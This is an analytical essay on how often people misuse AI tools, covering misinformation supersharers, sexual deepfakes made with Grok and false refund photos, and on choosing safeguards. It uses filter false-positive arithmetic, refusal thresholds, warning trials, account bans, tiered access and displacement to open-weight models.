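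These results strongly support studying the most active accounts separately, but not the idea that professionals are behind most falsehoods. Supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59% were women, and at most about 7% were bots. The later study found no sign of widespread automation, although Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers in 2016 automated their posts. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. In University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, 'supersharers' spread majority of fake news* (2019), Kenny Joseph, who co-wrote the 2016 study, calls the people in it "seemingly ordinary".

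The results also don't show that supersharers were lying. Both studies judged the website, not the story or the person posting it, so someone who sincerely believed every headline would still count. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say they don't know whether supersharers were engaged in activism, meant to misinform people or did so unintentionally. The 2016 study also found that 6% of the people who shared any political links had shared at least one from a fake news site. The behaviour therefore looks fairly common when measured by the number of people who did it, but largely confined to a tiny minority when measured by the number of links.

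Some kinds of misuse are much less concentrated. In the Grok sample, it takes at least 534 accounts to reach 80% of the confirmed sexual images of real people. Those accounts are only 2.7% of all that asked for an image, but about two-thirds of those that obtained a confirmed sexual image of a real person. The real concentration was probably higher, since the sample missed many repeat requests, and people who ask a chatbot for images aren't directly comparable with voters on Twitter. Still, a company that dealt only with its few busiest misusers would probably prevent a much smaller share of the harm from sexual deepfakes than of the false political links.

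### The case for counting ordinary people

Many people who would misuse a tool never do, because it takes too much effort or the idea never occurs to them. Bengio and colleagues note that many tools for making harmful fakes are now free or cheap, need no technical skill and let people remain anonymous. These changes raise the number of attempts in the model even if the share of willing people stays the same. Each attempt may also be more likely to succeed, because today's fakes are more convincing.

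The surge in Grok images shows how quickly attempts at misuse can multiply once people learn what a tool will do. A threat model based only on determined misusers would have left out most of those attempts.

Small harms also add up when each has its own victim. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8% of people said they had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography. Bengio and colleagues report that 2.2% of respondents in what appears to be the same survey said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The two questions may not have covered the same images. Careless answers could account for much of either figure, but the 2.2% leaves out victims who never found out.

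These harms rarely show up in official figures. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often don't report AI-enabled fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and many of the incidents in them became known because a journalist wrote about them. A spectacular fraud against a large company is likely to be recorded, but a thousand false refund claims against small cafés are not. People who base threat models on recorded incidents will therefore tend to overlook casual misusers.

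### When more fakes do not mean more harm

The expected-harm model assumes that every successful act adds the same amount of harm. This is probably wrong for political falsehoods. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have limited attention and that those who want false stories can already find plenty. An extra million fakes would mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers.

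Suppose that people in a country view false political posts $V$ times a month, however many such posts exist. If there are $M$ posts, each gets an average of $V/M$ views, so the total is

$$M \times \frac{V}{M} = V.$$

If the total audience for fakes were fixed, doubling the number of posts would halve the average audience for each, so doubling the number of people willing to make fakes would not change how many the public sees. Real audiences aren't completely fixed, and an unusually convincing or shocking fake could attract new viewers, but the harm would still grow more slowly than the number of fakes.

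Simon and Altay think that demand, not supply, explains who consumes misinformation. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. Better fakes might not add much, because a photograph taken out of context or a plain false statement is usually enough for readers who want to believe it. People also judge a video by who posted it, and AI can't easily make an unknown account as trustworthy as the BBC.

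The 2024 elections mostly fit this argument. Researchers in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes distribution as the main bottleneck for influence operations. According to Simon and Altay, the paper's analysis found that half of the AI use was not deceptive and that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI.

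Fake news can also reach people without changing their votes. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate very roughly that the presidential candidates would have had to spend $20 million on advertising to reach as many people as the supersharers did. But Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. If fake news works no better than advertising, even a large audience might have little effect on an election result.

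This evidence is good enough to reject predictions that fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections. It is less useful for predicting the effects of later tools. Fact-checkers may miss the best fakes, and the share of AI content could have been low partly because many people had not yet learned to use the tools. Simon and Altay themselves say that researchers need much better data and that subtle effects remain possible. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warns against mistaking this for stability.

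#### Harms that need no audience

Limited attention doesn't protect people from a fake aimed at them personally. A false refund claim needs to convince only one employee, whose job is to read it. A blackmailer needs only the victim's attention. A fake nude can ruin a girl's life at school if thirty classmates see it, even if nobody else does. In these cases, twice as many successful acts will mean roughly twice as many victims.

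Simon and Altay warn that concentrating on elections can distract from other harms, including racist harassment and fake nudes that drive women out of public life. They also argue that such abuse reflects the people responsible more than the technology, since racists and misogynists have always found ways to harm others. That may be true of determined misusers, but it doesn't fit the Grok surge, when the amount of abuse depended heavily on what the tool allowed and how many people knew about it.

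The same rate of willingness can have very different consequences. If 2% of people would make a fake of a politician, most of those fakes might go unnoticed. But if 2% would make a sexual image of someone they know, nearly every image has a potential victim, even if nobody else ever sees it.

### The few who would destroy the world

The refund cheat is at one extreme, and a person who would kill millions if it were easy is at the other. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Most people would never use one, but Bostrom argues that in a population of billions a few would, out of hatred, ideology or madness, and that a few would be enough to devastate civilisation.

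The arithmetic behind this is hard to dispute. If each person has a chance $q$ of being willing, the chance that a group of $N$ people contains at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If the rate of willingness $q$ is one in ten million, the chance of at least one willing person is about 10% among a million people and practically 100% among 700 million. When access is that wide, society can't rely on willing people being rare, so it has to make their attempts fail or keep the means away from them.

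The argument doesn't show that AI has created such a situation. Bostrom's imaginary weapon is easy to build and works nearly every time, but an attacker with a chatbot still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work. The argument shows that $q$ doesn't have to be large, but it doesn't provide a value for $q$.

#### Why a rate of lying cannot supply the missing number

The surveys on political falsehoods are a poor basis for estimating $q$. If 10% of people knowingly spread lies, we would still have to assume that, say, a hundredth of them would do something worse, and a hundredth of those something worse still. There is no evidence for these fractions, and getting from 10% to one in ten million takes three such steps, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

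People also have different reasons for spreading a political lie than for committing mass murder. Those who knowingly shared a fake political story rated amusement as their strongest motive, and many of those who spread a lie to help their side hope to live in the country it will govern, but mass murder serves neither aim. The restraints differ too, because someone who shares a lie that seems harmless may be entirely unwilling to do something obviously terrible.

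The available rates fall as the harm becomes more serious, from a quarter for cheating at dice to 1% or 2% for making sexual deepfakes. But these figures come from very different kinds of study, and even if they were comparable, we could not estimate the rate for the most serious harms from two rates for less serious ones.

Asking people directly would not work either. In the 2022 survey by Littrell and colleagues, about 14% of Americans agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Taken literally, that is 1.4 million times the rate in the invented example, one in ten million. Most of those who agreed were presumably expressing anger, joking or clicking without reading. If the invented rate were the true one, a survey of 16,693 people would have less than a 0.2% chance of including even one person who meant it, so practically every yes would be false.

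Records of people who have tried to commit mass murder are a better starting point, because an attempt is much stronger evidence of intention than a survey answer. There are few such cases, and Bengio and colleagues note that data on weapons development is often classified. The records also include only people who thought they had some chance of success with the tools of their time. If better tools persuade others that they could succeed, attempts could become more common even if no more people are willing.

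## Setting safeguards for casual and determined misusers

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a short warning deterred about a third of the young men who would otherwise have tried to enter a pornography site, while the rest went ahead. Companies that want to limit AI misuse therefore need cheap measures to deter casual misusers and stronger ones for people who persist. Nearly all of these measures also affect honest users, who usually outnumber both groups.

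### How often a filter is right

Suppose a company has a filter that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Each wrong flag is a *false positive*, meaning an honest user or request that a safeguard treats as misuse. If a share $s$ of the requests are misuse, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s + 0.01\,(1-s)}.$$

The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests.

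| Share of requests that are misuse | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | Honest requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 300 | 970 | 74% |
| 14% | 12,600 | 1,400 | 860 | 94% |

The first two rates resemble real ones. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that about 0.1% of UK searches on the pornography site Pornhub triggered a warning about child abuse images. In the Delft study of Grok, 3% of image conversations produced a sexual image of a real person.

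The 14% is the share of Americans who said in a survey that they share political information they believe may be false, but this formula needs the share of requests that are misuse. If 14% of a service's users each misused it once in a year, and every user made 500 requests that year, misuse would be 0.028% of requests. Between 2% and 3% of the flags would then be correct, instead of 94%.

The rate also has to come from the same kind of requests that the filter will check. The 1,526 confirmed cases in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* were 3% of the image conversations but less than 0.08% of the two million conversations that the researchers collected. If the hypothetical filter checked only the image conversations, it would catch about 1,370 cases and wrongly flag about 490 other conversations. If it checked all two million, it would catch the same cases but wrongly flag more than 20,000 others.

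Real filters can perform worse than the hypothetical one. The AI model in the Delft study wrongly flagged about 2.3% of non-abusive conversations, as judged against the human reviewer's decisions.

### When to refuse

Whether to refuse a request also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is misuse, $b$ the benefit lost by refusing an honest user, and $h$ the harm done by serving a misuser. Refusing loses $(1-p) \times b$ on average, and serving does $p \times h$ of harm. The company should therefore refuse when $p \times h$ is larger than $(1-p) \times b$, which is the same as

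$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

A request for a realistic picture of a spilled drink is a mild case. Suppose a refusal would deprive an honest user, who may be illustrating a café's staff manual, of a benefit worth $1. A false refund obtained with the picture costs the café $20, but if only one attempt in four succeeds, the average harm is $5. The company should refuse if the probability of misuse is above 1/(1+5), or 17%. If 0.1% of these requests are misuse, a flagged request has only an 8% chance of being misuse, so the company should grant it. If 3% are misuse, that chance rises to 74%, and the company should refuse.

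A severe case would be a detailed question about a dangerous virus. Suppose a refusal costs a genuine researcher $1,000 in lost time, while an answer gives a would-be attacker an extra 1% chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. The average harm from answering an attacker is then $20 million, and the threshold falls to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The company should refuse even if 9,999 of every 10,000 people who ask are honest.

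As in the expected-harm model, the answer in the severe case depends mostly on guesses about rare disasters. The rule also allows only two choices, but a company could add *friction* (a little extra effort, a delay or a warning that leaves the act possible) or ask users to prove who they are.

### Putting off casual misusers

#### Trials of warnings

The best evidence on warnings comes from studies of people looking for sexual material that is illegal or close to it. Few of these studies involve AI, but they record what people did when a warning interrupted them.

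Prichard's team set up a real fitness website and ran a fake advertisement on it from August 2019 to March 2020. The advertisement offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 people who clicked it were probably mostly Australian men aged 18 to 32, and they didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly sent 102 of them straight to the front page of a fake pornography site. The other 426 first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

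Without a warning, 60% tried to enter the site. The share was 43% with a text warning and 38% when the same text came with an animation of a man being arrested. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, Prichard and colleagues advertised "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a lawful stand-in for child abuse images. About 73% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 50% of those who saw one.

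The people who clicked past a warning seem to have been more determined than the rest. In the later trial, 79% of the warned people who reached the front page tried to enter, compared with 64% in the group without a warning. We would expect this if the warnings mostly turned away people who were only curious. But part of the difference may come from the extra click, because the warned groups had two chances to turn back and the others had one. Trying to enter also doesn't prove that someone would have uploaded a picture.

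A much larger study, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), looked at real searches. Since 2013, Google has shown a notice above the results when someone seems to be searching for child abuse images. In February 2025, it replaced a notice that was mainly about reporting such images with one about the consequences of looking for them and where to get help. The researchers, who include Google employees, measured how often people made another such search in the same session, before and after the change, in nine countries where the notice changed and five that had never had one. They treated the difference between the trends in the two groups as the effect of the new notice.

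Across more than a million sessions, the new notice reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points, or by 5.6 points in European countries alone. Better wording produced these reductions, but the effect of having a notice rather than none could be larger.

The study also illustrates the problem of false positives. The arrest of a former Danish politician distorted one week's results, apparently because many people searched for news about the case. Google showed the notice about 20 million times a month, but Umbach and colleagues point out that this figure includes people following the news. Treating each of those searches as an attempted crime would be a serious mistake.

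The Pornhub study covers a warning the site introduced in 2021 and reThink, a simple chatbot added a year later to direct people to a helpline. Over a year, about 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning. Nearly 82% of these triggered only one, but in 5,637 sessions users kept searching no matter how many warnings appeared.

Those numbers fit a pattern of many casual misusers and a few determined ones, but they don't show how many people the warning stopped. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning, and some people would have searched only once anyway. One person could also have had several sessions. Better evidence comes from July 2023, when the site switched the chatbot off. That month, 0.088% of searches triggered the warning, compared with 0.080% a year earlier, when the chatbot was on. The difference is small, and other things may have changed over the year.

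Warnings seem to have less effect on searches by people who have already gone to some trouble to stay anonymous. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested new warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet designed to hide its users' identities. Over 140 days, about 3.1 million searches triggered a warning. The new warnings raised the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link from 8.73% to 15.67%, but did not detectably reduce the share of searches that triggered a warning.

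The new page layout probably accounts for about half of the rise in clicks, because even a neutral message had a click rate of 12.17% on days when the site chose messages at random. A message about the harm to children worked best. The result on searches is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a fall of about a quarter. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that such searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, so earlier measures may have put off most of the people who were easy to deter.

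Interviews with offenders are less encouraging about warnings. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen an online warning, and those who had did not find it effective. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." But a study of people who offended can't include anyone who saw a warning and stopped for good, so its findings apply to determined misusers and can't show how often warnings work.

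Someone faking a refund photograph has less to fear than someone looking for child abuse images, so a warning may frighten them less. But they may also want the result less, which would make them easier to deter. A company could measure a warning's effect by showing it to a random half of the users who make a certain kind of request and comparing how many in each half go ahead.

#### Rules, labels and plain refusals

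A warning can also state a rule that people didn't know or preferred not to think about. Only 14% of people in Crest's survey knew the law on deepfakes, and some students can't tell which uses of AI count as cheating. A warning such as "Your course does not allow AI-written essays" would make it harder for a student to misunderstand the rule, whether by accident or because it suits them. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, people cheated less when the dial had plain labels.

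A visible label on the finished picture makes a fake less useful. A café won't refund a customer for a spilled drink if the photo of the spill is marked "made with AI". But a label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake.

Traceability means the company can connect a picture to the account that made it. This should deter people who count on nobody finding out, and Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when researchers could see the true outcome. But traceability can only deter users who know about it, so the company has to tell them before they make the picture.

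The company can simply refuse a few kinds of request. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a sexual image of a colleague, and a casual misuser will by definition give up when refused. The drop in such images after X and xAI restricted Grok suggests that refusals can prevent a great deal of misuse, although the trend may also have been fading. Refusals need to be specific, since a ban on the exact lie worked better than a general reminder to be honest in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

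### Stopping determined misusers

People who ignore a warning may still stop if they have to give their name or if they could lose their account. These measures cost more to run than warnings and intrude more on honest users, so it makes sense to keep them for serious harms or for people who have already misused a tool.

#### Identity checks and account bans

An identity check can deter casual users too, including ones who are doing nothing wrong. *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses* describes how young adults reacted when the UK began requiring pornography sites to check ages. Some watched less because the check was "too much effort", and others evaded it, though all were old enough to use the sites legally. An AI company that required everyone to show a passport before editing a photograph would probably lose many honest customers in the same way.

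Bans are better targeted, but they can't prevent an account's first case. In the Delft sample, the 839 accounts that obtained sexual images of real people had 1,526 confirmed cases. If X had banned every account immediately after its first case, 839 cases would still have happened, and the bans could have prevented at most the other 687, or 45%. The true share of repeat cases was probably higher, because the sample was incomplete.

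A company also shouldn't ban people based on a filter alone. Someone who makes 500 honest requests a year, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors are independent. A person should therefore review the evidence before the company closes an account. Investigation is most valuable when several accounts may belong to one operation, as in the campaigns that OpenAI disclosed, because investigators can find patterns across accounts that don't show up in any single request.

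#### Tiered access

Tiered access gives the public a limited version of a tool and vetted users a fuller one. Anthropic does this with two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have gone through a verification programme. One programme is for security teams and another is for life-science researchers.

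Anthropic first used the arrangement to release a model it had considered too dangerous for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had initially let only a handful of organisations use a model of this class because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released the first public version, Fable 5.

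Tiered access suits the severe case described earlier, in which the company should refuse a question about a virus even though nearly everyone who asks is honest. The company can answer a virologist at a known laboratory after a check, without having to give the same answer to strangers. The check raises the probability that the user is honest, which brings the risk below the threshold. It doesn't protect against a vetted person who turns out to be malicious, or someone who steals that person's login.

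The safeguards seem to hinder honest public users only slightly in most work. In Anthropic's own results on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The company attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A researcher who works only on dangerous viruses would notice a much larger difference.

The same approach would work badly for faked refund photos. Millions of people have ordinary reasons to edit photos of food, and no professional body could vouch for them. Even a thorough identity check would let most casual misusers through, because they are who they say they are.

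### Whether laws deter people

Two studies seem to suggest that laws against sexual deepfakes don't prevent them. In a ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws still reported making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The highest rates were in the United States and Australia, where some states had laws covering such images. The lowest rate was in Belgium, which they list among the countries with no legal protection. They conclude that the laws are an inadequate deterrent.

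The survey can't show how many people the laws deterred. If a law cut the rate from 4% to 2%, a survey taken afterwards would show the 2% but not the drop. Countries may also pass laws because they have a bigger problem, and since these are lifetime rates, some of the acts may be older than the laws. On the other hand, people may be less willing to admit to something illegal, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

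The second study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), measured forum activity before and after two events in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The study tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each, it combined data from sections with other kinds of pornography into a *synthetic control*, an estimate of how busy the deepfake section would have been without the two events.

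None of the three online communities showed a sustained fall in activity. On one forum, the deepfake section had on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more people who were new or had been inactive for two months. A section for AI-made images on the second forum had 103 more posts a week, and a request board on 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes, often of wives, classmates or co-workers.

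These results are good evidence that the law did not quickly deter committed forum users, but they don't show that it increased the number of deepfakes. Former users of MrDeepfakes may have moved to the other forums, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown. AI tools were also improving, which could have made the deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography even without the law.

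The law was also limited in scope and not yet fully in force. According to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), forum users knew that it applied to platforms and to people who share the images, but not to people who request them or teach others to make them. Platforms didn't have to remove reported images until 19 May 2026, well after the data on the three forums end.

Neither the forum study nor the survey followed casual misusers. A man who thinks of making one fake nude with an app, remembers that sharing it is a crime and drops the idea wouldn't appear in either. The warning trial by Prichard's team comes closer to testing such people, and a reminder of the law had a clear effect in it. A little-known law may therefore deter more casual misusers if the tool displays a warning about it at the moment of use.

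### Costs to honest users

Filters will wrongly flag a nurse who asks about overdoses, a crime novelist or a shop that sells swimwear much more often than the average user. An overall false-positive rate of 1% can hide a rate of 20% in one profession, so companies should measure the rate separately for the groups most likely to be wrongly flagged.

Honest users can object to a mistake only if they know about it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's developers on why Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. The developers explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. But they called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users whenever another model answered in place of Fable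 5.

For ordinary misuse, visible refusals seem clearly better than hidden ones. A safeguard can deter casual misusers only if they notice it, and an honest user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or appeal. The argument for secrecy is stronger when a company is investigating an organised group that would change its methods if it knew about the investigation.

Investigating misuse also requires keeping data about people who have done nothing wrong. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. It is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure. Keeping data seems reasonable for vetted organisations that have chosen a powerful tool, but it is harder to justify for people who use a chatbot for homework or medical worries. If misuse is 0.1% of requests and employees read every conversation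 that the hypothetical filter flags, 92% of what they read will be private conversations of honest people.

Keeping less data also makes it harder to study whether safeguards work. Google's limit on storing sensitive search data was one reason the researchers had only about three weeks of searches from before the new notice. To protect privacy and still have some data to study, a company can delete most conversations quickly and keep only anonymous counts of warnings, refusals and second attempts.

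### Misusers who switch to downloadable models

People can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, so the company that made it can't see their requests, warn them or ban them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites research that found many downloadable models for making sexual deepfakes. If everyone refused by a mainstream tool switched to one of these models, the refusals would protect nobody and would still inconvenience honest users.

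The refusal rule can include this possibility. If a share $r$ of refused misusers do the same harm with another tool, a refusal prevents only $(1-r) \times h$ of harm, so the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{b}{b+(1-r)\,h}.$$

If $r$ is 90%, the threshold for the spilled drink rises from 17% to 67%, and the company should grant many requests it would otherwise refuse. The threshold for the virus question rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 2,000, so the company should still refuse to answer it, even though this turns away far more honest people than attackers. Displacement is therefore a strong argument against strict safeguards when the misuse is petty, but a weak one when it is catastrophic.

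$r$ probably differs a lot between groups. It may be high for people on deepfake forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. But $r$ may be quite low for casual misusers like those who used Grok to make millions of sexualised images in 11 days. Other tools for making sexual deepfakes were already easy to find, and if most people who wanted such images had been willing to look for one, there would have been less reason for such a sudden surge.

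For people who do switch models, the remaining safeguards are outside the tool. Websites can remove the images, shops can check damage claims, and the police can investigate threats, whichever model made the fake.

### Choosing safeguards for an image-editing tool

Suppose a company's tool edits one million photographs a month. A review of a random sample suggests that 30,000 of the requests are for sexual images of real people, 5,000 are to add realistic damage to food or goods, and the other 965,000 are for ordinary edits. The 3% rate for sexual images matches the Grok sample, but Grok had become notorious for such images, so a real company would have to measure its own rate.

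The company should refuse to make sexual images of real people. In the Delft sample, only about 4% of the users who obtained such an image presented themselves as the person in it, so nearly all such requests are probably misuse. If each image does as much harm as 100 false refunds, or $2,000, and a refusal costs an honest user $10, refusing prevents more harm than it causes once about 0.5% of requests are misuse. The policy would still deny images to the few people who want them of themselves.

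The company uses the filter that catches 90% of these requests and wrongly flags 1% of other edits. It stops 27,000 of the requests and wrongly refuses 9,700 other edits, such as swimwear advertisements and medical pictures. At $1 each, those mistakes cost $9,700. The filter prevents $54 million of harm, or $5.4 million if nine in ten of the misusers get their picture elsewhere. It also misses 3,000 requests, so the company needs an easy way for victims to report images, and it should ban accounts once a person has confirmed the misuse.

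The damage pictures require a different choice. Suppose 10% of those 5,000 requests are meant to support false refund claims, each fake does $5 of harm on average, and refusing an honest user costs $1. Suppose also that a warning takes five cents' worth of each honest user's time and stops 30% of the cheats, roughly as in Prichard's trial.

| Policy | Cost to 4,500 honest users | Harm from 500 cheats | Total |
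|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Warn everyone who asks | $225 | $1,750 | $1,975 |
| Refuse every request | $4,500 | $0 | $4,500 |

The warning is the cheapest policy here, and remains so as long as misuse is between about 3% and 21% of these requests. But if it stopped fewer than 9% of the cheats, it would be worse than doing nothing. The company should therefore test the warning on half of these users before showing it to all of them. It could also mark the edited files so that shops can recognise them, and tell users that it does. The other 965,000 requests need no warning or identity check.

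After the launch, the company has to watch for safeguards that are too strict or too loose. They are probably too strict if reviewers read a random sample of refusals and find that most of the requests were honest, or if users win most of their appeals. Complaints that come mainly from one group, such as nurses or swimwear shops, suggest that a rule is badly drawn. If warnings appear too often, people start to click past them without reading, and a smaller share of them turn back.

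Safeguards may be too loose if victims or shops report fakes that the company had not noticed, or if accounts continue the misuse after a warning. A sudden rise in one kind of request may mean that people have just discovered what the tool will do, as they did with Grok. The company should also check a random sample of the pictures that the filter let through. In this example, about 0.3% of them would be sexual images of real people, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about 31. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about three, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

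The number of refusals is a poor guide by itself, because it can fall when fewer people try to misuse the tool or when the filter misses more of their requests. To find out which has happened, the company can regularly test the filter with known examples of misuse and count how many it still catches.
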